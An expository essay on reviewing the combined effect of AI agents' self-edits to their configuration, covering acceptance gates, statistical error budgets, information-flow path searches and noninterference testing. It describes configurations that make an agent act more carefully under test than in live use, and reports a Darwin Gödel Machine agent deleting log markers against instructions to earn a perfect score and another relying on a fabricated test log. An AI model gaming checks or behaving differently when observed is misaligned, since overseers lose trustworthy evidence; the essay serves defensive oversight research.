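# Cumulative review of AI agents' changes to their own configuration

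## How an agent's configuration changes and how it can come to depend on its environment

Cumulative review means examining the combined effect of all the changes an AI agent has made to itself since people last checked it in full. These agents consist of a language model, whose trained parameters stay fixed, and an editable configuration (many papers call it the harness), which includes prompts, rules, memory, skills, tools, permissions and control code. Some agents now propose changes to their own configuration, and an evaluator accepts or rejects each proposal.

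Reviewers who judge proposals one at a time can miss interaction failures, in which changes that are each acceptable do harm in combination. An especially awkward case is a configuration under which the agent behaves differently in tests and in live use, because good test results are then weak evidence of how it will behave at work.

### What a configuration contains

*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists seven jobs that a configuration does while the agent runs. It controls the loop in which the model calls tools, reads the results and stops. It shows the model the available tools and skills. It assembles the context, which is the text the model reads at each step, from instructions, earlier dialogue and anything else someone has arranged to add. It keeps memories between sessions, shortens the context when it gets too long, and hands work to sub-agents. It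 holds the sandbox, the permissions and the logs.

Wei and colleagues classify changes to an agent's configuration by the role of the edited part, whether it is prose or program code. A new instruction or memory alters what the existing machinery reads, while a new tool or a rewritten routine for building the context alters the machinery itself. Changes to shared machinery can also affect components that nobody edited, because they alter those components' inputs.

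Letting an agent edit its configuration costs developers less than retraining the model, and it works with commercial models whose weights are unavailable. The changes are also easier to review, because anyone can compute and read the exact difference between two versions of a configuration (the diff), whereas finding out how two sets of model weights differ in behaviour can take new experiments.

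### The loop of proposal and acceptance

The agent works through a batch of tasks under its current configuration, then uses the record of what went well and badly to propose a change. An acceptance gate, an evaluator outside the agent's control, tests the proposal and decides whether to keep it. If the gate accepts the proposal, later runs load the new version, and the previous one becomes the parent version. Wei and colleagues write this as H_k = Update(H_{k−1}, B_k), where H_k is the configuration after round k and B_k is the batch of runs made under H_{k−1}. When the gate accepts nothing, H_k = H_{k−1}. They place the final assessment, including the records that determine the score, outside the agent's reach.

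In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that runs this loop on its own source code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for real systems, so the Darwin version relies on benchmarks instead. Each round starts with a parent agent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent adds to its own code one new feature suggested by an analysis of its test logs. The resulting child then attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts fifty more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest children are tested on 200 in all. Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, which tests agents on repairing real software faults, rose from 20% to 50%. The gains came from changes such as more precise file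 editing and a step that generates several solutions and picks the best.

A child agent enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code. A low score only reduces its chance of becoming a parent, and the ancestry of the best agent on SWE-bench includes two dips in performance. As Wei and colleagues point out, an archived version affects an agent in service only after someone promotes it into the system that later tasks use. Promotion brings in all the edits in that version's ancestry at once.

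In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, hand-written procedure generates suggestions for what to change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. It can change its prompts, tools, memory, logging, error handling and control flow. The evaluator, task data, model and number of rounds stay fixed, as does the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. On a test of predicting which papers a conference had accepted, accuracy rose from 0 to 0.71, though part of the gain came from learning to answer in the required format.

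Without being asked, the hyperagents also wrote themselves a performance tracker and a persistent memory, and later edits built on both. The best grader of Olympiad mathematics in one run seems to have needed only five code edits, but those edits drew on insights and tools from earlier generations. Harmful changes can presumably combine across generations in the same way.

Newer designs change parts that earlier designs kept fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task, so new versions arise during use. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a system in which the agents and their evaluators evolve together. Its developers stress that the work is preliminary. When an evaluator changes along with the agent, scores that a reviewer compares from different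 months may no longer measure the same thing.

Even a fixed gate can let small losses build up. Suppose that at each round u the gate allows the agent's average loss on some older set of tasks to rise by at most ε_u. Wei and colleagues show that the total rise between round s and round k can then be as large as the sum of the allowances, ε_{s+1} + … + ε_k. A gate that allows a rise of one percentage point per acceptance therefore allows up to thirty points over thirty acceptances, though the actual rise may be far smaller. The bound also covers only performance on tasks, so a gate could enforce it strictly and still admit a configuration that behaves differently when it is being tested.

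### Environment-sensing logic

Environment-sensing logic is any part of a configuration that makes behaviour depend on signs of where the agent is running. It has three parts:

- a signal from the environment, such as a server name or an account type;
- a carrier that stores the signal or passes it on, such as a log, a memory entry or the context;
- a decision that depends on what the carrier holds.

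If any part is missing, the dependence is gone.

Most software has logic that responds to its environment, for good reasons. Engineers try out changes in staging, a copy of the live system that customers never touch, and some behaviour should differ there. A program in staging should send its emails to a dummy inbox and charge a pretend credit card. Its logs should record where each entry came from. A ban on all environment-sensing logic would therefore block many sensible uses. Such logic becomes a problem when it changes the behaviour that the tests are supposed to measure.

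An invented example shows how ordinary maintenance can lead there. An agent looks after a company's files and databases and deletes old records without asking. Over several weeks, it submits three proposals.

The header edit writes the environment's name into the header of every log entry, because engineers have been confusing staging logs with live ones. The context edit copies the header fields into the context that all parts of the agent share, so that error reports include them. When the context contains the word "staging", the profile edit selects the configuration's existing "careful" profile, under which the agent asks a person before it deletes anything. The stated reason is that several teams share the staging data and have been losing each other's work.

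| Configuration in force | Asks before deleting in staging | Asks before deleting in live use |
|---|---|---|
| Original | no | no |
| After the header edit | no | no |
| After the context edit | no | no |
| After the profile edit | yes | no |

Each proposal has a decent reason behind it, and none makes any test result worse. The profile edit even improves the results, because the tests run in staging and the agent is now more careful there. In live use the agent is as careless as it was at the start, but the tests no longer reveal this. Before the profile edit, a tester who told the agent to clear out old records would have seen it delete them without asking, and might have had the fault repaired. Now the tester sees it stop and ask. This can do harm if somebody relies on that observation, for example by giving the agent wider permission to delete in the live system.

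Separate proposals introduced the signal, the carrier and the decision. To see the path that connects them, a reviewer has to analyze the whole configuration as a graph, with a line wherever one part feeds another. No person or model in the story intended to make the tests misleading.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permission to store a piece of information from that information's authority to influence a later decision. This distinction helps explain what went wrong here. The environment's name entered the configuration as a convenience for people reading logs, but it eventually determined whether the agent asks before deleting, and no proposal had explicitly requested that authority for it. The survey concludes more generally that legitimate information can become unsafe through reuse, when an update gives it a longer life, more authority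 or a wider scope than it had when it was valid.

The property that the example lacks is noninterference: changing a given input, in this case the signs of being in a test, never changes the behaviour under study. Language models vary from run to run, so the condition has to concern probabilities. For every task x,

P(agent asks | x, staging) = P(agent asks | x, live).

The original configuration behaves badly, but it satisfies the condition because it behaves equally badly in both places. Noninterference guarantees only that a test is informative.

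### Evaluation awareness

A model may also work out that it is being tested. This ability, called evaluation awareness, comes from training and resides in the model's parameters, so it needs no rule in the configuration and no diff will show it. A reviewer can delete the profile edit if they find it, but deleting configuration text does not remove the model's ability to recognise a test. What any test of the current configuration can miss therefore depends heavily on how often current models recognise that they are being tested.

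The two can also work together. Suppose a reviewer removes the profile edit but leaves the header and context edits in place. The word "staging" still appears in the context at every step, and a model that associates the word with tests may act more carefully without an instruction to do so. The configuration then supplies the signal and the carrier, but the model supplies the decision, so a search of the configuration for a suspicious condition would find none.

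### Evidence from related failures

Neither the paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine nor the one on hyperagents reports an agent that built logic for distinguishing tests from live use out of accepted proposals. Zhang, Hu and colleagues write that they found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents they generated. Such a case may exist elsewhere, but for now the evidence comes from related failures.

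The closest of these occurred when Zhang, Hu and colleagues set the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its own model. When the context grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a plausible tool command and plausible output without running anything. To measure this, the researchers had the agent's code write special markers into the log at every real tool call. A checker, hidden from the agent while it edited itself, then searched the model's own text for those markers, since any found there had to be imitations. One agent got the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications by removing the markers from the log, against an explicit instruction. This left the checker with nothing to find but did not fix the fault.

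In this case, a gate gave a full score to a change that left the fault in place. This is not environment-sensing logic, since a single edit was responsible and nothing in it distinguished a test from live use. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, the markers were part of the assessment because the score depended on them, but they were in code that the agent could edit. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that the developers caught the edit quickly because the archive keeps a traceable history of every change.

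The same account describes a carrier that misled the agent. The agent had made up a log showing that its unit tests passed. Its logs became part of its context, and it later took the invented result as proof that its code worked.

Hyperagents provide a harmless example of something similar to the decision part. One meta agent wrote itself guidance to attempt fundamental changes when more than five rounds remain, refine existing mechanisms when three to five remain, and make only conservative fixes after that. Other edits added statistics from the evaluation logs to the meta agent's prompt. In one case, this exposed a reviewer that was accepting 99% of papers, and after a correction its accuracy rose from 49% to 63%. Both kinds of edit are sensible and neither involves telling a test from live use, but they show that agents will make their instructions depend on their circumstances and feed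 log data into prompts without being asked.

### What a reviewer might examine

Chen and colleagues distinguish the local question of whether one update changes what earlier information is allowed to do from the longitudinal question of whether repeated choices shift the agent over time. There are four candidates for what a reviewer should examine to answer these questions.

The reviewer can examine each proposal on its own, reading its diff against the parent version and testing the result before it persists. The reviewer can also examine the whole current configuration, however it came about, to see how its parts combine. A third option is to trace each component's origin through a provenance record, which lists the proposal that introduced the component, its source, the evidence for it and the assumptions behind it. Finally, the reviewer can measure how far the current configuration has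 moved from an approved baseline, a stored version that passed a full review, and then either restore that baseline or approve a new one, which is called re-baselining.

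## The case for judging each change on its own

Most software teams review changes one at a time, for good reasons. A person can read a ten-line diff in full, alongside its author's stated purpose. If results get worse after a change is accepted, that change is the most likely cause, and it is easy to return to the parent version. *HarnessX* (2026), a system for building and evolving agent configurations, automates much of this process. It keeps a description and a rollback version for every accepted edit, and archives rejected edits with the reasons for rejection. It can also require a person's approval for edits above a chosen level of risk, though the automated experiments never used this option.

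Reviewing single changes also scales well. A configuration may grow to thousands of lines, but a reviewer who trusts the parent version only has to work out what the latest change does to it.

### The induction argument

Let S(H) mean that configuration H is safe in some exactly stated sense. Suppose S(H_0) holds for the original configuration, and the gate accepts a step from H_{k−1} to H_k only if it preserves S. Then S(H_n) holds after any number of accepted steps, in any order. Programmers use the same reasoning to prove that a loop never breaks a rule, by showing that the rule holds at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves it.

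Judging each change on its own can also catch interaction failures. When changes are harmful only in combination, the configuration stays safe until the last of them is made. A reviewer who actually checks whether each change preserves safety will reject that last change, without needing to look at the history.

In the example of the agent that deletes old records, the profile edit is the last ingredient. If S is noninterference, every version before the profile edit satisfies S, and the edit breaks it. The gate accepted the edit because it checked whether any test result had got worse instead of whether S held.

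The induction needs three conditions, and all of them are demanding.

The check has to cover the resulting configuration, not only the text of the diff. Whether the context edit puts the environment's name into the shared context depends on the header edit, which the gate accepted earlier and is no longer in the diff. A reviewer therefore has to know what the new lines connect to. For a property like noninterference, the reviewer may have to trace paths through the whole configuration at every step, in which case reviewing one change takes about as much work as reviewing everything.

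The property also has to be the same at every step. "No worse than the parent version" does not qualify, because the standard moves with each accepted change. If the gate tolerates small losses, they can add up. The chain also breaks if someone changes the tests or the definition of safety partway through without checking the current version against the new standard.

Finally, the argument requires a check that never errs. Every real check sometimes errs, so it matters how well the argument holds when errors are rare.

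### How errors add up

Suppose that the gate accepts each unsafe proposal with probability δ, independently of the others. The chance that it accepts at least one of n unsafe proposals is

1 − (1 − δ)^n.

With δ = 1% and n = 100, this chance is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. After 300 unsafe proposals it is about 95%. Only unsafe proposals count toward n, so if one proposal in ten is unsafe, the chance reaches 63% after about a thousand proposals.

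Assuming that errors are independent is a simplification, because an agent often submits variants of the same idea, and the gate may get all of them right or all of them wrong. Without independence, the chance of at least one false acceptance can be lower or higher than the formula gives, but it cannot exceed nδ. A single false acceptance breaks the induction, because every later step then starts from an unsafe parent.

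### How noisy real gates are

Many gates run a set of tests once and keep the change if the score goes up. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a score varies when the agent hasn't changed. They ran one finance agent seven times on the same 18 questions, and a judge model marked the answers against 149 criteria. The agent passed between 105 and 123 of them per run. Between one run and the next, 15 to 28 criteria flipped from pass to fail or back.

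They then let an optimisation loop edit the agent. The loop ran the 18 questions once for each change and accepted any change that raised the pass rate by at least one percentage point, provided that costs rose by no more than half. It accepted a new paragraph in the system prompt that raised the count from 109 to 116, the same difference as between two earlier runs of the unaltered agent, which had scored 116 and 109.

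Adding another paragraph raised the count to 130, higher than any run of the original. When the loop added more instructions to that version, it scored 113 and 117, which suggests that 130 was partly luck. The 130 version had gained 14 percentage points on the questions used for selection, but it gained 1.5 on nine questions the loop had not used, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.3 to +7.2.

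Single runs can still reveal large effects. When Galeone and colleagues asked the same loop to cut costs, it moved document reading to a cheaper model and added some instructions on tool use. Costs on the unseen questions fell to about a third, far outside the normal variation. The evidence comes from one agent and nine test questions, but it illustrates the general problem that a single run isn't enough to distinguish a small improvement from chance.

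Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, measured how well a gate's own tests predict later results. Their agents trade in simulated markets and store what they learn in skill documents. After each decision, the researchers tested every candidate document, accepted or not, on episodes not used in the selection. The gate's tests matched these results 56.9% of the time under an open acceptance rule and 55.8% under a rule with extra checks for improvement and regressions, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

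The extra checks reduced the rate of harmful acceptances from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the rate of missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%. Lin and colleagues point out that the stricter gate did better mainly because it accepted fewer changes, and that it was no better at recognising good ones.

### Better tests for a single change

A gate that keeps every change with a higher score is like a researcher who tests many hypotheses on the same small dataset and publishes every positive result. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the effect on small Qwen2.5 models solving school mathematics problems. The gate scored each edit to the system prompt on 40 problems. When no large improvement was available, it accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. On 120 fresh problems, 72% to 100% of those edits brought no gain, and the weakest agent ended up 4.9 percentage points worse than it started.

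PACE replaces this rule with a bet. The gate runs the parent version and the candidate on the same problems and ignores those on which both are right or both are wrong. It starts with a stake E = 1. For each remaining problem, let w = 1 if only the candidate is right and w = 0 if only the parent is. The stake then changes to

E × (1 + λ(2w − 1)).

With λ = 0.5, a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The gate accepts the candidate when the stake reaches 1/α. For α = 5% this threshold is 20, and eight straight wins are enough to reach it. If the candidate is no better than its parent, wins are no more likely than losses, so the stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the gate ever accepts such a candidate is at most α.

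This guarantee is anytime-valid: it holds however often the gate checks the stake and whenever it stops. Clear cases therefore finish early. In tests where one large improvement was hidden among noisy edits, PACE accepted only that improvement. The simple gate accepted about three edits per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no gain. When the available improvement was smaller, about 18 percentage points, PACE captured about 14 of those points.

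A more recent gate gives extra weight to things the agent could already do. An average hides this kind of damage: an edit that solves eleven new test items and breaks ten old ones still raises the score. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, count the wins w and the regressions ℓ, and accept an edit only if it passes three checks:

- w − λℓ is positive, with λ at least 1, so that breaking an item costs at least as much as solving one earns;
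- an exact binomial test finds the wins too frequent, relative to the regressions, to put down to luck;
- the edit breaks no more than a set share of the items that the agent already solved.

With λ = 1, an edit with five wins and three regressions fails the binomial test, while an edit with eight wins and no regressions passes. Wang and colleagues tested the gate on agents that edit a skill document, using five benchmarks and four models. Under the simple rule, accepted edits broke 2.4% to 45.6% of the items the agent had previously solved. Under SAGE, the range was 0% to 5.1%, and final scores were 8.73 points higher on average.

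These are large gains from an easy change to the gate, and a team that reviews changes singly should probably adopt a similar gate. But neither gate bounds the chance of an error over a whole run. At α = 5%, PACE allows up to five false acceptances, on average, for every hundred proposals that bring no gain. Both gates also reuse the same test items across proposals, so later proposals can overfit to those items. Wang and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover this, and ZayxShawn relies on experiments to address it.

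### A shrinking error budget

To bound the error over a whole run, the gate can become stricter as it goes. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, gives the gate one error budget δ_0 for its entire life and divides it among the tests. The k-th confirmation of a change may use only

δ_k = δ_0 / (Z · k · log²(k + 1)), where Z = Σ_{j≥1} 1/(j · log²(j + 1)) ≈ 3.39.

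These shares add up to exactly δ_0, however long the run lasts. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false acceptance is at most δ_0. This holds even if the tests aren't independent, but every test that could have ended in acceptance must use up a new share, even if it ends in rejection.

Sengupta points out that replacing the constant Z with 2, which might look natural, makes the shares add up to about 1.69 δ_0, so the gate would exceed its budget unnoticed. An earlier schedule avoids this but requires the number of tests in advance, which nobody knows for an agent that keeps changing.

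Using the budget's shares as the error levels in PACE's betting rule shows the burden the budget imposes. The numbers below use δ_0 = 5% and λ = 0.5.

| Test | Permitted chance of false acceptance | Straight wins needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.1% | 9 |
| 10th | 0.026% | 21 |
| 100th | 0.0007% | 30 |
| 1,000th | 0.00003% | 37 |

The evidence required grows slowly, but it soon exceeds what a small test set can provide. With 40 problems, as in the PACE experiments, the hundredth proposal would have to win on 30 and lose on none. ZayxShawn tried a related correction that also became stricter over the run, and it sometimes missed the one real improvement available.

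Sengupta's own gate runs the parent and the candidate on the same tasks with matched random seeds. It accepts the candidate if

L(δ_k) − ε · W₁ ≥ −t.

L(δ_k) is a conservative lower estimate of the average gain in reward that stays valid each time the data are checked. W₁ measures how far the edit has shifted the distribution of rewards, and ε estimates how strongly the agent's changes affect the data the gate later uses to evaluate the agent. The tolerance t lets slightly negative estimates pass.

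The guarantee assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that someone knows an upper bound for ε. The gate also widens its margin of error when the parent's results drift over time, but the theory behind that correction deals with drift from outside causes, not drift that the agent causes. Sengupta writes that the statistical parts are established but that nobody has proved the combination safe for an agent that generates its own proposals. The live coding experiments left this gate out because it took too long to run, so their good results are not evidence for it.

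The budget limits how often the gate mistakes a change that doesn't raise the reward for one that does. It therefore limits unsafe changes only to the extent that the reward measures safety.

### Can a gate stay safe and keep accepting improvements?

A gate can always avoid false acceptances by rejecting everything. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, therefore asks for two things at once:

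Σ δ_n < ∞ and Σ TPR_n = ∞.

Here δ_n is the chance that the gate accepts the n-th change if that change is unsafe, and TPR_n (the true positive rate) is the chance that the gate accepts it if it is safe. If the δ_n have a finite sum, the gate has a positive chance of never accepting an unsafe change. If the TPR_n have an infinite sum, the agent never stops improving, counting every accepted safe change as an improvement.

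Scrivens proves that a gate that classifies changes by their features cannot meet both conditions if δ_n shrinks like a power law, that is, if δ_n ≤ c/n^p for some p > 1. The proof starts from a standard inequality,

TPR_n ≤ C · δ_n^β, with β between 0 and 1.

The constant C depends on β and on how different safe and unsafe changes look to the gate. If the gate lowers δ_n, the upper bound on TPR_n also falls. If δ_n follows a power law, TPR_n is at most a constant times n^{−pβ}. When β is close enough to 1, pβ exceeds 1 and the sum of TPR_n over all n is finite, so the agent can expect only finitely many improvements.

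The main assumption is overlap, meaning that any set of features found in some safe changes is also found in some unsafe ones. The distributions of safe and unsafe changes must also not differ too much, as measured by Rényi divergence in Scrivens's analysis. The basic theorem also assumes that both distributions stay the same over time.

The theorem does not cover schedules that shrink more slowly than every such power law. Scrivens gives 1/(n ln² n) as an example and notes that the best possible classifier could then, in principle, meet both conditions. Sengupta's error budget has the same form, so the impossibility result does not rule it out.

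But meeting the conditions eventually may be little comfort. Scrivens also calculates the most that any classifier can achieve in N steps with a total allowance B for false acceptance:

U*(N, B) = N · TPR_best(B/N).

TPR_best(δ) is the highest true positive rate that any classifier can reach with false acceptance rate δ. Suppose the features of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart, and B = 1. Then the gate can accept, on average, at most about 9 out of 100 proposals, 33 out of 10,000 and 87 out of a million, even if every proposal is safe. A gate whose features better separated safe from unsafe changes could accept more.

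Scrivens then describes a gate that avoids the limit. It starts from a version θ_0 that someone has verified as safe with a margin m. If a change of size d can shift the system's behaviour by at most L·d, every version closer to θ_0 than m/L is safe. The gate accepts those versions and rejects the rest, so it never accepts an unsafe version, and it can accept safe ones at a steady rate.

Scrivens explains the escape as a difference between classifying and verifying. The more basic reason is that no unsafe version lies inside that region, so the overlap assumption fails. Any gate that can identify a region free of unsafe changes escapes in the same way.

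However, the agent has to stay near θ_0. Scrivens calculates that for a model with seven billion parameters, only about two training steps fit inside the safe region. The gate measures distance from a fixed, verified original rather than from the parent version, so the positive result supports comparison with a baseline more than judging each change by itself.

This mathematics concerns continuous changes to numerical parameters. Scrivens warns that it may not apply when changes come from a discrete set, and edits to prompts, rules and code are discrete. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect a trade-off between safety and improvement for an agent's configuration, but it doesn't prove there must be one.

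### What a perfect comparison with the parent leaves unexamined

Even a noise-free gate that always correctly identifies whether a new version does better than its parent on the tests can't assess how that version behaves in situations the tests leave out. ZayxShawn acknowledges this limit for PACE. If no test triggers the harm that a safeguard prevents, deleting the safeguard doesn't lower the score, and the gate may even count the saved time as an improvement.

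A perfect comparison can also miss a change that matters only later. The header edit improves no test result, so a gate that required improvement would reject it. But engineers need this kind of maintenance, so a practical gate has to accept changes that leave results the same. Under that rule, the header edit passes without any check on how a later edit might use the new header.

*HarnessX* describes a real case of such a build-up. Its gate rejects any edit that makes the agent fail even one task it previously solved, with two attempts allowed per task. Five consecutive edits of the same type passed, while dependencies between them built up below the level the gate could detect. The sixth brought a visible drop of 14.0%, although no single edit had violated the rule. The developers call this a structural limitation of judging edits one at a time.

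The profile edit would pass a perfect gate even if the tests covered both staging and live use, because it has wins in staging and no losses in live use. A reviewer can find the fault only by comparing the new version's behaviour in staging with its behaviour in live use, and comparing the new version with its parent doesn't show that difference.

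## The case for re-analysing the whole configuration

In the example of the agent that deletes old records, the fault is a path from the environment's name to the setting that controls whether the agent asks before deleting. A reviewer can search the current configuration for such paths without knowing which proposal added which part.

Re-analysing the whole configuration also removes the main weakness of the induction argument, which is that it assumes the parent version is safe. A reviewer who starts afresh after every accepted change gets another chance to find a fault that earlier reviews missed. The gain is smaller if the reviewer's tool has a blind spot, because the tool will miss the same fault every time.

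### Searching for paths

The search has six steps:

1. List every component that can affect what the agent does, including prompts, memory stores, tools, permission rules and control code.
2. Note what each component reads and what it writes.
3. Draw an arrow from each component to every other component that reads what it writes.
4. Mark the environment signals.
5. Mark the consequential decisions, such as whether to delete, pay, send or ask for permission.
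6. Look for a chain of arrows from any signal to any decision.

If S is the set of signals and D the set of decisions, the search returns

{(s, d) : s ∈ S, d ∈ D, s ⇝ d},

where s ⇝ d means that a chain of arrows leads from s to d. After each accepted change, the reviewer updates the graph and searches again. In the example, the search goes as follows.

| Configuration in force | New arrow | What the environment's name can reach |
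|---|---|---|
| Original | none | nothing |
| After the header edit | environment's name → log header | log header |
| After the context edit | log header → shared context | log header, shared context |
| After the profile edit | shared context → profile selector | log header, shared context, profile selector, deletion |

The arrow from the profile selector to deletion existed from the start because the original configuration had a "careful" profile. The profile edit completes the path by adding the third new arrow. If the agent had proposed the same edits in a different order, the last one would still have triggered the alarm.

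Many paths are legitimate, such as the one that sends staging emails to a dummy inbox. The reviewer can approve these once, keep a list of them, and look only at new paths after each accepted change.

### Drawing the arrows automatically

The search takes a computer almost no time, but drawing the arrows is hard. In an ordinary program, a function call or an assignment shows that one part affects another. Agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, hide many of these links. For example, a developer may let two agents share a memory by giving both the same session. One agent can then read what the other wrote, although no function call connects them.

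Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFlow*, built a tool that recovers such links from source code. It recognises 143 constructs from five frameworks and draws three graphs over the same components. They show which parts belong to which agent, where control can pass and where information can flow. Their main search looks for prompt text that can influence a sensitive tool. It reports a prompt, an agent and a tool if all of these hold:

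- information can flow from the prompt to the agent;
- the agent can come to run the tool;
- the agent's context can enter the tool's arguments.

The search found such risks in 238 of 5,399 public agent programs. It took a median of 14 seconds per program, which is fast enough to repeat after each accepted change.

A reviewer looking for environment-sensing logic could keep these graphs and start the search from environment signals instead of prompts. How well that would work is unclear. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) surveys similar tools, which check properties such as workflow structure, the effects of tools, sandboxing and privacy leaks. It doesn't list dependence on signs of being tested.

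Someone also has to mark the signals and decisions. The system in *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) uses a language model to label each point in the data flow by the type of sensitive information it carries. The system then ranks risky operations by severity, exposure to user input and data sensitivity. A model could label environment signals in the same way, but if it overlooked one, the search would miss every path from it.

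*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) illustrates why an analysis tool has to trace values instead of just listing dangerous operations. Three agent tools each contain the same operation, which runs a system command. In the first, the agent's input goes straight into the command. In the second, a constant overwrites the input first, so the agent has no influence over the command. In the third, the input reaches the command as in the first, but the tool also has a list of permitted commands.

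Cui's analyser follows assignments backwards through the code and drops the link when a constant replaces the value. It processed 67 code repositories in 50.8 minutes and found a possible link from an input to 41% of 23,866 sensitive operations. The analyser finds evidence of influence but doesn't prove it, so most link names begin with "may". The work is a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed.

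### Noninterference compares pairs of runs

A path shows that the environment could influence a decision. The property the reviewer actually wants is noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it for systems with several groups of users. One group does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. For every sequence of commands w and every user u in the second group,

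output to u after w = output to u after w without the first group's commands.

For an agent, signs of the environment correspond to the first group's commands, and the agent's consequential decisions correspond to what the second group sees.

The equation compares two runs, so no single run can show whether it holds. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, contrast this kind of requirement with rules such as "never write to the network after reading a file", where the log of one run can prove a violation. They call a property of a set of runs a hyperproperty. A log that shows the agent asking before it deletes staging data is reassuring only if the agent would also ask in live use. A monitor that judges live runs one at a time can detect that the agent deletes without asking, but not that it behaves differently in tests.

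*Model Checking Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2021) describes self-composition, which turns the comparison into an ordinary check when the program is deterministic. The checker joins two copies of the program into one larger program, gives both copies the same inputs except for the one under suspicion, and looks for any point where their outputs differ.

Language models make random choices, so two runs can differ even when the environment has no influence. For such systems, security researchers have a weaker form of noninterference, called generalised noninterference. *Concurrent Hyperproperties* (2023) explains that for any two runs, there must be a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the visible events of the other. Anything an observer might see under one secret must therefore also be possible under every other. According to *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification*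 (2022), this kind of property is much harder to verify than plain noninterference.

The weaker property is also too weak for agents. An agent that asks in 99% of staging runs and 1% of live runs could satisfy it, because asking and not asking are both possible in both places. The condition for agents therefore has to compare probabilities.

Clarkson and Schneider illustrate another pitfall with a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among the three at random. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the weaker property holds. If the system is then restricted to always output the secret bit, it does nothing that the original could not do, but it reveals the secret.

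A change can therefore break such a property without adding any new behaviour. The profile edit is similar, because it only makes the agent use a cautious profile it already had. A reviewer who automatically approves every change that only restricts the agent would approve this edit.

### Safe parts can form an unsafe whole

In the example, neither the code that writes log headers nor the profile selector alone makes deletion depend on the environment. Checking each component once and then trusting any combination of them would therefore miss that dependence, although it would save work.

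More careful checks of the parts can fail too. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, examined when secure parts form a secure system. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved his conjecture that noninterference holds for the whole system when the parts are connected without feedback, so that no part's output can reach its own input. With feedback it can fail, although they also found a way to connect the parts that preserves it.

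Agents that edit themselves have a lot of feedback, because they later read the memories they write and their logs can become part of their context. The favourable case in Zakinthinos and Lee's theorem therefore rarely applies to them.

In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld found a similar problem with a form of noninterference that practical tools such as Jif and SPARK Examiner enforce. Two systems that each satisfy it can be insecure when they run side by side.

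Some stricter properties do carry over from the parts to the whole. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one, restrictiveness, which limits what users can infer about sensitive information. Connecting any collection of restrictive systems produces another restrictive system. A team could require such a property of every component, but would then have to verify it for prompts and memories as well as code. *Verification of Hyperproperties* (CPS-VO, 2015), a page about a research project that Clarkson led, still described building secure systems from parts with known security properties as an unsolved problem.

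### Testing in pairs

The definition of noninterference also suggests a test that needs no graph. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) states a simple form of the property, in which any two runs with the same permitted inputs should produce the same observable output. A tester can run the agent twice on the same task, changing only the cues about its environment, and compare the outputs. In the example, one pair of runs is enough to raise suspicion, and a few more would be conclusive.

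Both runs have to start from the same stored state, or a memory from the first could affect the second. The tester should compare only the behaviour under study, since some differences, such as where emails go, are intentional.

Weak dependences take many runs to detect. Suppose the tester runs the agent n times in each environment and compares how often it asks. If it asks about half the time, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about

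1.96 × √(0.5/n).

With 100 runs in each environment, the margin of error is 14 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 4,800 runs in each. Rare effects of the environment are also easy to miss. If the environment changes the agent's behaviour on only one task in a hundred, a random sample of 300 tasks has about a 5% chance of including none of them.

Paired runs also have a limit that more runs cannot remove. Testers can vary only the signs they know about, and the agent might recognise staging by something else, such as obviously invented customer names. Testers also cannot let the agent delete real records, so the "live" runs usually take place in a sandbox made to look live. Both runs in a pair are then staged, and comparing them cannot reveal whether the agent's behaviour depends on a sign present in both.

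Path searches and paired runs work well together. The search shows which signals the configuration reads, so the tester knows what to vary, and the paired runs show whether a path makes a difference in practice. Wang, Hou and colleagues suggest a similar combination, in which static analysis finds feasible paths and automated tests then check them to rule out false alarms.

### Why the graph cannot be exact

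In program code, an assignment shows which value affects which. Prompts have no equivalent, because the model reads its whole context and any phrase there might affect any action. Overwriting a variable always breaks the link to its old value, but a model told to ignore the environment's name may fail to do so. Memory is also hard to analyse, because the source code shows that an agent reads and writes a memory store but not what the store will contain next month.

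The cautious solution is to assume influence wherever it is possible, which is called over-approximation. In the example, this means drawing an arrow from the shared context to the model and another from the model to the deletion tool. The analysis then raises the alarm one step earlier, at the context edit, because the environment's name has now reached the model that decides what to delete.

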